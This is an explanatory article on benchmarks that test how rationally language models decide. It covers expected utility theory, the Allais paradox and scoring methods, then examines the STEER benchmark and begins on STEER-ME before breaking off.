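# Benchmarks that measure the rationality of language models' decisions

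## What it means to score a choice as rational

A rationality benchmark tests a language model's decision-making by giving it a large set of decision problems, recording which options it picks, and computing a score. The problems come mostly from economics and psychology, and involve gambles over money, failing projects, purchases on a fixed budget, and simple games against an opponent. Interest in such tests grew as people began to use language models as agents that make or recommend decisions. The practical reason, given in *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), is that someone who wants to hand decisions to a model has to decide which model to use, how to prompt it, and whether to trust it.

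It is harder to set a standard for scoring choices than for scoring arithmetic. For example, in one item (a question with its answer options), the model might choose between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise.

A 50% chance of $100 pays $50 on average, which is $5 more than a sure $45. A risk-neutral chooser, who values a gamble at its average payoff, takes the gamble. Suppose that extra money matters less to someone else the more of it they get, so that an amount is worth its square root to them. The sure $45 is then worth √45, about 6.7, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. This chooser takes the $45, and would take any sure amount above $25, whose square root is 5. Neither chooser has miscalculated, so marking either answer wrong means assuming something about what money is worth to the person choosing.

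### Expected utility

Economists and philosophers use the word utility for the number that expresses how much an outcome is worth to a chooser. The expected utility of a gamble is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

EU = p₁ · u(outcome 1) + p₂ · u(outcome 2) + …

Both choosers in the $45 example maximize expected utility. They differ only in the function u, which is a straight line for the risk-neutral chooser and a square root for the cautious one.

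These utilities can be inferred from a person's choices between gambles, so nobody has to state them as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives them either Cardiff or Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff is then adjusted until they no longer care which option they get. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

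Researchers measure a language model's attitude to risk in much the same way. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) and sure amounts of 5 to 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, well below the gamble's average payout of 10. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which amounts to risk neutrality because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token.

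The same researchers got different results when they used dollars and raised the amounts. Their gambles paid either half or one and a half times the average. When the average was $10, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of it to avoid the risk, and when the average was $10 million, about 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from nothing to about 8%. (The square-root chooser would give up about 7% at every level.) So if the item offers a sure $8 million against a gamble that averages $10 million, Sonnet will usually take the sure money, which is wrong by the risk-neutral standard but may be perfectly sensible by another. Mikaelson and colleagues note that a cautious choice can come from a dislike of risk or from having little use for more money, and they did not try to separate the two.

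But some of the choices that a risk-neutral standard penalizes are errors. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles whose average outcome was better than the alternative, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84%. Caution could explain that gap, but it cannot explain why Sonnet 4.5 also took 11% of the gambles whose average outcome was worse than the alternative, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2.

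### The four axioms

The usual argument for expected utility as a standard rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They set out four conditions on preferences, now called the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four exactly when the chooser maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

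*Completeness* means that, for any two options, a chooser judges either that one is better or that they are equally good. Two investment portfolios are easy to compare, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone who cannot rank these outcomes, and does not consider them equally good, violates completeness.

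*Transitivity* means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. The standard defence of it is the money pump. Suppose a person has the first two preferences but prefers juice to tea. Starting with juice, they swap it for coffee, swap the coffee for tea, and then pay a dollar to swap the tea for juice. They end up with the juice they started with and a dollar less, even though they preferred to make each swap.

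*Continuity* requires that, for any best, middle and worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. It follows that a chooser should accept a risk of even a terrible outcome in exchange for a better prize, if the risk is small enough. Many people who say they would never risk death for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

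*Independence* means that mixing the same thing into two options, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. Suppose you would rather have a concert ticket than a football ticket. Someone now offers a coin flip in which heads wins the ticket of your choice and tails wins an umbrella. You should still name the concert, since the umbrella is the same either way. (Raman and colleagues use "independence" for another condition, that a third option on the menu should not change the preference between the first two.)

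The axioms don't specify which utility function a chooser should have. Someone can be cautious, reckless or indifferent to money and satisfy all four. Either answer to the $45 item is compatible with them, and unless the chooser refuses to compare the options, it takes at least two choices to expose a violation. Raman and colleagues take their right answers from the axioms, but for some items they therefore had to assume risk neutrality about money as well. They adopted this assumption as a simple reference point and do not defend it as correct in every circumstance. The axioms also have critics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility.

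### How people should choose and how they do choose

A normative theory of choice is about how people ought to choose, and a descriptive theory is about how they actually do. Expected utility has served as both. The best-known evidence against it as a description is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. It is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which decides the prize:

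| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Many choose A, the certain million, and then D, because the odds of winning are poor with both C and D, and D has the larger prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), Slovic and Tversky found this pattern in 17 of 29 subjects (59%) in 1974.

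No utility function fits a preference for both A over B and D over C. Preferring A to B means that u($1M) is greater than 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u($0). Subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves 0.11 u($1M) greater than 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u($0). Preferring D to C gives the opposite inequality, after subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides. The two preferences also violate independence. The last column of the table is identical within each pair, so under independence it should not affect the choice, and without that column A is the same option as C and B is the same as D.

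One can conclude that most of those 29 people made a mistake, or one can side with Allais, who thought the pattern reasonable because someone who picks B in the first choice and loses has given up a certain million, while the second choice offers no certain million to give up. Language models learn from human writing and may well pick up human habits of choice, so a benchmark's makers have to decide whether to reward or penalize a human-like answer. Raman and colleagues include such pairs and treat the common human pattern as the error, but they also let users of the benchmark reward resemblance to people.

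### Three ways to score

The most familiar method uses an answer key, which lists the options that the makers count as correct. The score is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the key. A key is well justified when every plausible utility function gives the same answer. For example, nobody who prefers more money to less should pay $80 to finish a project that will bring in $70, whatever they have already spent on it. The key for the $45 item is only as justified as its assumption of risk neutrality.

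Many realistic settings have no answer key. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, could not credibly produce one for a study of insurance claims, because it would have meant paying experts to decide each case, and experts differ. Using actual outcomes as the key does not help much, because a person can make a good decision to gamble and still lose.

Helzner's alternative is to score consistency among the chooser's own answers. Suppose a model takes $45 over the gamble, and on a later item takes the same gamble over a sure $60. If it also prefers $60 to $45, its preferences are circular, which one can establish without knowing its utility function. The idea predates its use on language models and also applies outside gambling. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to probability judgments. For any two events, the probability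 of A plus the probability of B must equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. One can check a forecaster's probabilities against that identity without knowing the outcome. GPT-4 failed this check, as people do. Economists have a similar test for purchases on a budget, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

A model's choices can be more or less consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) scores independence as the fraction of cases in which a model keeps its preference after the researchers mix the same third lottery into both options. Helzner fits a single number, α, to a whole set of choices, assuming that the probability of picking an option is proportional to e raised to the power α × EU, where EU is the option's expected utility. At α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows they approach strict maximization of expected utility. In simulations,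 α could be estimated fairly precisely from the choices, but the underlying beliefs and utilities could not.

A model can choose consistently and still disagree with an answer key, or match the key on one item and be inconsistent across the rest. Consistency alone is also a weak requirement, since a model that always preferred less money to more would meet it. Researchers sometimes strengthen the requirement by giving the model a goal. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the prompts for the independence test tell the model to maximize money. This makes the test easier to run, but the score then partly reflects how well the model calculates.

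The remaining method uses paired items, two versions of a question that differ in one detail that should not affect the choice. The score is the difference between the answers. If a model takes the $45 in 70% of trials when that option comes first and in 50% when it comes second, the order of the options has shifted its choices by 20 percentage points. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) builds 324 questions per model from three basic gambles. It crosses two frames, two option orders and three instructions about explaining the answer, and it shows the gambles either as stated odds or as a history of past payoffs. Paired items overlap with tests of consistency. For example, *Sparks of Rationality* treats a choice that reverses when the options are swapped as a failure of completeness.

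This scoring rests on the assumption that the changed detail should not affect the choice. That is a safe assumption about the order of the options, but a doubtful one about who gets the money. When Mikaelson and colleagues changed only the recipient of the tokens, the model Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount 1.82 tokens earlier for a human than for itself. They do not call this a bias, because they would expect a model that takes human preferences into account to be more cautious with someone else's winnings. A difference of zero does not prove good judgment either, since a model that always took the sure option, however small the amount, would get a perfect score on every pair.

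### Why the questions come from templates

Few benchmark makers write all their items by hand. Instead, they write templates that each yield many items. The simplest templates have gaps to fill, such as "You can take $X for certain, or a P% chance of $Y." A program fills in the numbers and works out the correct answer, which under risk neutrality is the gamble whenever P% of Y exceeds X. A template can also be an example question with instructions, which a language model uses to write similar questions, as in the work of Raman and colleagues.

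One reason is the number of questions needed. Raman and colleagues judged it impractical to write enough by hand for statistically meaningful results. A model that gets 70% of some type of question right in the long run will often score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 of them, but on 500 it will usually score within about 4 points of 70%.

It also helps if the questions are new, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. A model may then recall an answer without working it out. Giving the questions new numbers and stories makes verbatim recall useless, although a model can still learn the pattern.

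Templates also let the makers raise the stakes, move the question from finance to medicine or reverse the options while keeping everything else the same. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote a single gamble in 37 ways that kept its content ("5 in 10 times" for "50%", for example) and in 31 more by adding a sentence that should not change a settled preference. But items from one template resemble each other, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 unrelated questions would, and the 4-point margin above is too narrow.

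## STEER: questions generated for 49 elements of economic rationality

STEER, short for Systematic and Tuneable Evaluation of Economic Rationality, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from hand-made templates. Raman and colleagues split rational decision-making into dozens of narrow skills, which they call elements, and test each one separately. One element is ignoring money already spent on a failing project, and another is finding the winner of an election under a given voting rule. The separate scores show where a model goes wrong, which an overall average would hide.

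### From arithmetic to auctions

The elements fall into four settings, which the authors divide further into 19 modules.

| Setting | What its modules cover | Elements defined | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | arithmetic, optimization, probability, logic, theory of mind | 14 | computing an average payoff, Bayes' rule |
| Single-agent decisions | the axioms of utility, cognitive biases, risk-neutral choice | 18 | transitivity, ignoring sunk costs |
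| Multi-agent decisions | one-shot, sequential and repeated games, games with hidden information | 14 | best response, Nash equilibrium |
| Decisions on behalf of others | voting, fair division, auctions and other mechanisms | 15 | Borda count, choosing an auction format |

Hardly any of the questions in the foundations setting involve a decision, but they test arithmetic, and an arithmetic error can lead to a bad decision. In *Rationality Report Cards* (2024), a talk about the benchmark he helped to build, Leyton-Brown showed that GPT-4 Turbo could add two whole-dollar gambling losses, but its total for three losses with decimals was exactly $2,000 too high. The setting also covers theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. In one example, Sam leaves a red ball in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sam is out, and the model has to work out where Sam will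 look for it.

The single-agent setting contains the axioms and the well-known biases that depart from them. STEER defines the element for each bias as avoidance of that bias, so a high score on "avoidance of sunk cost fallacy" means that the model ignored sunk costs.

In the multi-agent setting, the payoff depends on what someone else does. The easiest element is reading a payoff table, and the hardest involve games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In the last setting, the model chooses for a group. It might have to count votes or judge whether an auction's rules give bidders a reason to lie about how much they value the item.

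Raman and colleagues report 64 elements, but their appendix defines 61, and Leyton-Brown counted 60 in his talk. The team had 24,500 questions ready for 49 of the elements, an average of 500 per element. At the time of the talk, experiments on parts of the multi-agent setting and on deciding for others were still under way.

### Which elements depend on which

Some elements depend on others. For example, a model cannot reliably choose the gamble with the highest average payoff if it cannot compute an average. STEER represents these dependencies as a graph that links each element to the simpler ones it requires.

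The worked example in STEER is the iterated removal of dominated strategies, an element from game theory. Suppose you and a rival each own a café and must choose whether to open early or late. Your rival earns more by opening early whatever you do, so you can rule out the rival opening late. If you earn more by opening late when your rival opens early, you can then rule out opening early yourself, even if it would have earned you more against a rival that opened late.

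To answer correctly, a model has to read the payoff table, understand what the other player believes, find the best reply to a given action, and spot options that are never worth choosing. That last step requires a consistent ranking of payoffs, which the benchmark tests by checking whether the model's preferences are transitive and whether it ignores irrelevant alternatives. If a model fails the café problem, its scores on these simpler elements may show where its reasoning first fails.

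The graph can also show when a model succeeds at an advanced task but fails at its parts. Such a model may do worse if the advanced task is worded differently, so Raman and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning and measure it separately.

### One element from template to question

The element "maximize expected utility" requires a model to pick the option with the highest average payoff. In his talk, Leyton-Brown presented a template for generating questions that test this element. It contains an example about two card games, ALPHA and BETA, each with an entry price and its own odds, and instructions to write one more question about gambling. The new question must have a brief story, a possible loss only in the second option, and named placeholders in place of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo receives the template together with a fixed opening line that casts it as an economics research assistant.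 It is given the same prompt many times to produce many questions.

One of the resulting questions was set in a casino with two slot machines. Another was set at a carnival but otherwise kept almost every word of the example, including the names ALPHA and BETA, so questions from one template can be very similar. The casino question also mistakenly had a fixed "30%" in place of a blank. Unless someone catches this, the number filled into the neighbouring blank may give probabilities that do not add up to 100%.

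Each template belongs to one domain, such as job offers or medicine, and usually to a grade level from 1 to 13 that reflects its difficulty. The authors wrote five templates for each combination of domain and grade, and between 10 and 40 for each element. Difficulty depends on the element. For example, harder arithmetic questions use numbers with more digits, and harder transitivity questions require the model to order four objects instead of three. The authors call their exact choice of grades "somewhat arbitrary".

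Two finished items for this element differ in both respects:

- *Job offers, grade 3.* Job P pays $82,500 a year. Job Q pays $75,000 plus a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The model has to name the job with the higher expected salary.
- *Medical devices, grade 4.* Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of making 500 worse. Drug Y has an even chance of saving 1,000 or making 1,000 worse. The model has to decide which one the company should proceed with.

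The drug question has the higher grade because both of its options have two possible outcomes, whereas job P has only one. Job Q averages 75,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = $85,000 and beats job P. The drug question does not specify how bad it is to make a patient worse compared with how good it is to save one, a judgment the salary question does not require. The answer does not depend on that judgment, because drug X saves more patients on average (525 against 500) and harms fewer (325 against 500). With slightly different numbers, the correct answer would have depended on it.

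A model can fail in different ways on the same element when the domain changes. Leyton-Brown asked GPT-4 Turbo two questions on this element, one about slot machines and one about jobs. On the slot machine question, it made small multiplication errors but chose the better machine. On the job question, it correctly calculated that one offer was worth $95,684.56 on average, but chose it over a guaranteed $96,480. Multiple-choice scoring marks the first answer right and the second wrong, although the arithmetic was better in the second. According to Leyton-Brown, GPT-4 Turbo consistently struggled with job-market problems.

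### Sunk costs, and why the right answer has to vary

The sunk-cost template works in the same way. In its example, a factory has already cost money, but its expected value has fallen. The manager can pay a further sum to complete it or abandon it. From this, the model generated a question about software that a competitor's product had made less valuable. Once the gaps are filled with numbers, comparing the remaining cost with the revised revenue gives the correct answer. The money already spent is a distractor for the model being tested.

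Some transcripts from the talk illustrate why the items must include projects worth finishing as well as projects worth abandoning. In one, $700 million had been spent on an AI project, the expected gains had fallen to $473 million, and finishing would cost another $500 million. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly recommended abandoning it. Leyton-Brown then lowered the remaining cost to $400 million, so that finishing would bring in $73 million more than it cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo again recommended abandoning the project, this time incorrectly, with the comment that one should not consider sunk costs.

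A model with this habit has learned to recognize a textbook situation and give the usual advice, so it would do very well on a test in which the right answer was always to abandon the project. Only items in which continuing is the better choice can distinguish this habit from an actual comparison of future costs and gains.

In a third transcript, written in the second person, GPT-3.5 Turbo made the opposite mistake. The project had already cost $800,000, and finishing it would cost another $650,000 and bring in $400,000. The model recommended finishing because the loss would supposedly be slightly smaller, but finishing would raise the total loss from $800,000 to $1,050,000. These are single conversations, though Leyton-Brown chose them as representative.

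### Checking the questions

A program removed the badly formatted questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and two people then read a random sample of the rest. They checked whether each question had the intended style and difficulty and tested the right element, and they judged 98.54% of the sample valid. The lowest rate for any element was 97%, for avoiding the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it.

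It is not clear how many questions Raman and colleagues read. In the introduction, they put the number at 2,450, or 10% of the 24,500 questions, but in the methods section they describe 100 checks for every combination of element, domain and grade. With 49 elements and at least two combinations for each, that would be at least 9,800 checks. The version in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning has the same discrepancy. The validity rate does not quite fit 2,450 questions either, since 2,414 valid questions would be 98.53% and 2,415 would be 98.57%.

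The discrepancy has little effect on how to read the results. If the sample was random, only 1–2% of the questions are bad, far too few to explain GPT-4 Turbo's 36% error rate.

Raman and colleagues do not describe a separate check of the answer keys, though a valid question can still have a wrong or missing answer. One of the illustrations in their appendix has no single right answer. The question is which candidate wins under Copeland's method, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival they would beat head to head. Candidates A and B tie because each beats two of their three rivals. This illustration may not be among the items the models answered, but a reader could easily miss this kind of error, and computing the answer would easily catch it. The same group did compute answers for its later microeconomics benchmark, described by Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) in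 *STEER-ME*.

### Fixing an answer key where the axioms do not

Every question has exactly one correct option, although the axioms don't determine most preferences. STEER often states the preferences in the question, so that the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's own. For example, if you would rather play tennis than run, and rather run than swim, then transitivity requires you to choose tennis over swimming.

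An item on the endowment effect uses the same device less successfully. In it, you once received a wallet at a gift exchange and declined to trade it for a friend's hat. You have since lost the wallet. At another exchange you receive a hat, and a friend offers you a wallet for it. The consistent answer is to trade, since you preferred the wallet before. But you may have kept the wallet the first time only because you already owned it, which is the bias the item is meant to test. Raman and colleagues define the element as asking no more for a thing you own than you would pay to acquire it, but the item contains no prices.

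Leyton-Brown also let the model make the earlier choice itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo swapped a baseball cap for sunglasses, giving a preference for sunglasses as its reason. In the follow-up, it had sunglasses and agreed to swap them for a cap, giving the same reason. This version reveals an inconsistency without assuming anything about what the model should prefer.

Other questions specify the goal. In the job question, the goal is to maximize expected salary, and in a question about a game, it can be to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such questions have clear answers, but they test whether a model can follow an instruction, not what it would choose if the goal were left open.

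For the remaining items, STEER assumes that utility is linear in money, which means the decision maker is risk-neutral. In one example, an investor chooses between a guaranteed $10,000 and a 50% chance of $25,000. The gamble averages $12,500, so it is the right choice under this assumption. The chooser with square-root utility from the $45 example would take the guaranteed sum and be marked wrong. The element is called "avoidance of risk-averse behavior", which makes clear that the answer key penalizes risk aversion.

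The assumption is less visible among the cognitive biases. Raman and colleagues write that an agent who satisfies the axioms will not have these biases. This is true of the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to sure things. In their example, the first choice is between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45, and the second is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The second choice divides each chance of winning by four, so under expected utility, anyone who takes the $30 in the first should choose the 25% chance of $30 in the second.

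The reflection effect, by contrast, need not violate any axiom. In the illustration, people choose between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and then between a sure loss of $50 and a 50% chance of losing $100. They tend to take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. This fits a utility function in which each further dollar gained adds less and each further dollar lost hurts less. To show that someone was inconsistent, one would have to find the same pattern at different levels of wealth. Assuming linear utility would not show inconsistency either, because the options in each pair would then be equally good.

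An example question for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, has a different weakness. After entry fees, one card game gives an even chance of winning $5 or losing $10. The other gives a 40% chance of winning $5 and a 60% chance of losing $7. The second loses 30 cents less on average, so a neutral chooser would pick it. Someone who counts every loss double would also pick it, so the answer doesn't show whether the chooser is loss-averse.

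### The scoring formulas

*Exact-match accuracy* is the ordinary score for a test with an answer key:

a = correct answers / all questions

This number is hard to compare across elements. A score of 50% is what guessing would earn on questions with two options, but it is twice the guessing rate on questions with four. *Normalized accuracy* is supposed to remove the difference. Raman and colleagues describe it as the accuracy minus the guessing rate g, divided by the guessing rate:

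normalized accuracy, as printed = (a − g) / g

They add that the result lies between −1 and 1, which holds only for questions with two options. With four options, g is 0.25, and a perfect model scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3. The usual correction for guessing divides by the distance between guessing and a perfect score:

normalized accuracy, usual correction = (a − g) / (1 − g)

This gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, however many options there are. The two formulas agree when there are two options and come apart when there are four:

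| Options | Exact match | As printed | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | −1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 75% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 100% | 3 | 1 |

The STEER paper probably uses the usual correction for guessing but describes it incorrectly. It interprets GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.33 as a third of the way from guessing to perfect answers, which is what that correction measures.

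By exact match, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 61.7% of questions correctly and Llama-2 70b, an open model from Meta, answered 41.7%. Yet their normalized accuracies are almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.29. Under the usual correction for guessing, a 20-point drop in accuracy would lower the normalized score by at least 0.2 if the drop were the same for every number of options. To produce the published averages, Llama-2 70b would have to do much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions with few options and much worse on questions with many. Perhaps some answers count differently under the two measures. Either way, it is safer to compare models by exact match.

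*Expected calibration error* measures whether a model's confidence is justified. One sorts the answers into bins by the probability that the model gave its top answer. The authors use ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1. The error is

ECE = Σ bᵢ · |pᵢ − cᵢ|

where bᵢ is the share of answers in bin i, pᵢ is the accuracy in that bin, and cᵢ is the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 40% of its answers with 95% confidence and gets 80% of those right. It gives the other 60% with 65% confidence and gets 60% of those right. Its error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09. Low error does not imply good decisions. A model that guessed between two options, and put a probability of 50% on each, would have an error of about zero.

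*Domain robustness* is the model's exact-match accuracy in its worst domain:

domain robustness of an element = minimum over domains of a

A model's accuracy in its worst domain is useful for someone who wants to know how badly it could do, but chance biases this number downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five domains, with 100 questions in each. Its lowest measured accuracy will be about 65% on average, because the lowest of five noisy results tends to fall below the true value. The bias grows with the number of domains an element has.

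*Dependency robustness* compares an element s with the simpler elements beneath it in the graph. Writing r for the score relative to guessing, it is

D(s) = Σ |r(s) − r(x)|, summed over every simpler element x with r(x) < r(s)

If a model scores 0.6 on an advanced element and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on the simpler ones, only the two scores below 0.6 count, and D is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Despite the name, a higher number means less robustness. A model that does equally badly on every element gets 0, the best possible value. Because D is a sum, elements with many prerequisites can reach higher values than elements with few.

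### The report card

Raman and colleagues let users choose the elements, domains, grade levels and metric that matter to them, because they do not want to rank models' rationality by a single number. A web interface turns the results into a STEER report card. A hospital might look only at single-agent decisions in medical domains. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for human subjects can score it higher for reproducing human biases.

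The selection affects the score considerably, so a score from a report card means little without the rubric that produced it. In the sample report card, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a normalized accuracy of 0.429 on questions from grades 2 to 8, with one solved example in the prompt. Its normalized accuracy across the whole benchmark, without an example, is 0.307.

### Results from early 2024

The authors report testing 14 models, although their main table has results for 13. All of them are now old. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always produces its most probable next word. These are some of the averages over the whole benchmark, without solved examples or requests for an explanation:

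| Model | Exact match | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.6% | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.7% | 0.31 |
| Llama-2 70b | 41.7% | 0.29 |
| Falcon 40b | 34.6% | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 13b | 16.4% | −0.30 |
| Llama-2 7b | 9.1% | −0.43 |

Larger models did better, and those with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could not reliably beat guessing. Part of this gap probably comes from small models often producing text that matches none of the options, rather than from poor rationality. Llama-2 7b scored 9%, which is hard to explain by poor judgment if every question has two to four options, because random guessing would then score at least 25%. In *STEER-ME*, Raman and colleagues note that answers matching no option can push a score below the guessing rate, and they count only the valid options there.

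GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by only two points on average, though it won nearly all of its head-to-head comparisons with other models. GPT-4 Turbo's results fell steadily with grade level. It closed about three quarters of the gap between guessing and perfect answers on the foundations (grade 0), and about half in grades 3 and 4. It did no better than guessing from grade 9 onward, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to that level from grade 7. In their introduction, Raman and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo's performance "excellent" up to grade 5, which is generous given these figures.

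Many of the grade 9 questions involve payoff tables. On "best response", both GPT models did worse than guessing, with normalized accuracies of −0.12 and −0.21. The task takes little strategic insight, since the opponent's action is given and the model has to find its own highest payoff against it. A transcript from Leyton-Brown suggests that the errors come partly from losing track of the numbers. In a card game, the opponent would get 14.34 for playing a jack and 17.37 for playing a king. GPT-4 Turbo applied the right rule, that the opponent should pick the larger payoff, but recommended the jack because it had matched 17.37 to the wrong card.

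A model can also describe a voting procedure correctly and still fail to apply it. Under the Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and each rank is worth a number of points. GPT-4 Turbo described this system correctly for an election with four candidates but then named Z as the winner. By the points it had described, candidate C wins by 552 to 451.

#### Domains

Even models with a high average on an element could do badly in one of its domains. Variation across domains was largest for sunk costs, where GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the most bias on questions about investing in medical projects. GPT-4 Turbo varied widely on "maximize expected utility" and did worst when choosing between medical treatments, where its choices became more erratic rather than consistently more cautious or more daring.

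STEER suggests that training with human feedback may have taught the model to treat medicine as a sensitive subject, but it does not test this. The lower score might also partly reflect harder questions, since medical questions may require comparing different kinds of outcome, as with the two drugs, whereas salaries are already in dollars.

#### Explaining before answering

All the models improved on average when asked to explain their reasoning, either in a separate call before picking an option or in the same call. The gains were largest on questions at low grade levels and on those testing biases in choices involving chance. GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.08 to 0.51 on avoiding the certainty effect and from 0.39 to 0.87 on avoiding the reflection effect. If those questions have two options each, it went from 54% to 75% correct on the first and from about 70% to 93% on the second.

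The same model could look almost random or fairly competent on one bias, depending on whether it wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning models, which do so by default, became common only after these tests, so there is good reason not to treat the early scores as a description of language models in general. The paper describes its results as lower bounds because a better prompt might have raised them.

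According to the paper, scores rose with up to three solved examples in the prompt and declined with four or more. But the paper lists only zero, one, two, four and five examples as settings, so it is unclear where the result for three comes from. In his talk, Leyton-Brown reported improvement from one example to two and decline from two to five.

#### What the graph revealed

Models nearly always did worse on an advanced element than on the simpler ones it requires. The notable exception was Nash equilibrium, where they did better than on one of its prerequisites, the iterated removal of dominated strategies. Raman and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in their test. Its questions on Nash equilibrium evidently included too few games that can be solved by crossing out bad options, such as the game with the two cafés.

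### No human scores and no rerun

Raman and colleagues did not give the questions to people, though they write that doing so would be very useful, so it is unknown whether a typical adult would score above or below 63.6%. Most people without training in economics would probably struggle with the payoff tables and auctions as well. The questions on sunk costs and the certainty effect are designed so that the common human answer is wrong, so a model could outscore people on those and still do worse than them at ordinary arithmetic. A comparison would need human scores for each element.

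Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 49 elements on models from 2025 or 2026. *STEER-ME* covers 27 models, including some newer ones, but uses a different set of elements. The closest thing to a rerun is an experiment with 28 models and a combined list of 124 elements. MS2Discovery (2025), a Canadian research institute, described it when announcing a talk by Leyton-Brown, but gave no scores.

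Current models would almost certainly do much better on many of the items. The questions on expected salary, for example, require the same calculation as the favourable gambles that GPT-5.2 almost never turned down in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. Results are harder to predict for the elements on which GPT-4 Turbo scored at the guessing rate. Current models should no longer have trouble reading a payoff table, but when a question is ambiguous or its answer key assumes linear utility, a more capable model may have good reasons to pick an option that is marked wrong.

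## STEER-ME: rewritten templates and computed answers in microeconomics

STEER-ME extends STEER to markets in which no single buyer or seller is large enough to affect the price. A small farm, for example, can take the prices of wheat and corn as given and work out which crop pays better without thinking about its rivals. Economists call such a farm a price taker. Raman and colleagues built STEER-ME because STEER covered games, votes and auctions but mostly left out price takers. They released a preprint in February 2025 and presented the work later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

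A typical STEER-ME item states the demand curve, production function or utility function, and a program computes the answer from it. This makes the answer key hard to dispute, whereas some STEER keys rest on an assumption about what money is worth. However, the STEER-ME items read more like exercises from an economics course than like decisions.

### The 58 elements

| Setting | Elements | Examples |
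|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 22 | how much to buy at a given price, how many hours to work, how to spread spending over several years |
| Production | 16 | the cheapest mix of workers and machines, the most profitable investment |
| Whole markets | 10 | adding up the demand of many buyers, finding the price at which supply equals demand |
| Efficiency and intervention | 10 | what buyers and sellers gain from trade, what a monopoly or a tax costs society |

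Six more elements test the mathematics these problems need, such as derivatives and systems of equations. Raman and colleagues defined all 58 elements but wrote questions for only some of them. Their preprint gives the number as 30 in one place, 35 in another and 37 in a third.

Each element can appear in up to ten domains, including consumer goods, medicine, sports and gambling. Questions can be written from five perspectives, about "I", "you", or a third person who is a man, a woman or of unstated gender. Many elements also have several types of question. For example, one type of profit-maximization question asks for the highest possible profit, and another asks how much labour is needed to earn it. STEER-ME leaves out combinations that make no sense, such as a theorem about efficient markets in a gambling story.

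### How auto-STEER makes a question

For STEER, GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions by imitating an example. The newer method, auto-STEER, first has a model rewrite each hand-made template for other domains and perspectives, then generates questions in the same way.

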